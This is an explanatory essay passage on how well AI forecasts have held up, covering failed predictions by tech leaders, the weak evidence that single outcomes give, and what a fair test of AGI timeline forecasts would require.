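Company leaders' forecasts have also been wrong, because they expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The oldest failed prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

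One success in five is compatible with Todd's verdict that leaders were only slightly too optimistic, though it looks much worse. The website selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are often the most extreme, and counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure. Todd's rule allows for delay. If events that leaders predict within six months usually take six to eighteen, many of their deadlines will pass before the events happen.

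For a twenty-year probability, how late a prediction turns out to be matters much more than whether it missed its deadline. If leaders who say AGI is three years away are too optimistic by the same factor of up to three, AGI would take at most nine years, which is still within the twenty-year window. But that factor comes from predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it applies to a harder goal further away. The delay could be longer, since sixty years have already passed on Simon's twenty-year prediction.

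### How much a score can tell us

An accurate one-year forecast is weak evidence that a twenty-year forecast will be accurate, because small errors compound. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI to triple each year and another expects it to grow 3.3-fold. After a year their forecasts differ by 10%, which is too little to show who is right if the measure is at all noisy. After twenty years they differ by a factor of nearly seven. Growth may also stop for a reason neither forecaster has considered, such as a shortage of chips, and a successful one-year forecast won't reveal that.

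A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was right. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high" by the end of 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI counts the 30% as an underestimate. The outcome alone doesn't show that, but the forecasters' written reasons do suggest that they misjudged how much AI could help a novice.

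AI Forecast Ledger's one success has the same problem. It credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had actually put the chance at 16% or more, while Christiano, who disagreed with him, had said 8%. Both thought it would probably not happen. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a likelihood ratio of about 2.

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years and another gives it 60%. If AGI arrives in time, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 2, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the first by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster would take about sixteen independent questions on which they disagreed this much, or about 320 years if they were twenty-year questions asked one after another.

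### What a fair test would need

A fair test therefore needs many questions, with dates three to ten years ahead. Forecasters would have to write down probabilities in advance for precisely defined events, and someone else would have to judge the outcomes. The test should count every forecast, including those that nobody quotes. It should give partial credit for nearly correct dates and compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend continues.

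The questions must also be ones that people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late would answer differently. Benchmark scores don't meet this requirement if Erdil and Lifland would predict the same scores. It would be better to ask what share of remote jobs AI can do without supervision, or how quickly an AI learns an unfamiliar job.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey comes closest so far to a test of earlier estimates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that researchers expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within a decade, so people could later check the forecasts. That decade has now ended. The median forecast for AI to write high-school essays was 2026, but language models could do it about three years earlier. The median forecast for driving a truck was 2027, so it is not due yet.

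Even a test like this would provide less evidence than it seems to, because one cause can make many forecasts wrong. Someone who underestimated language models in 2016 would have predicted dates that were too late for essay writing, translation and programming. If the errors on thirty milestones have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much evidence as three independent errors.
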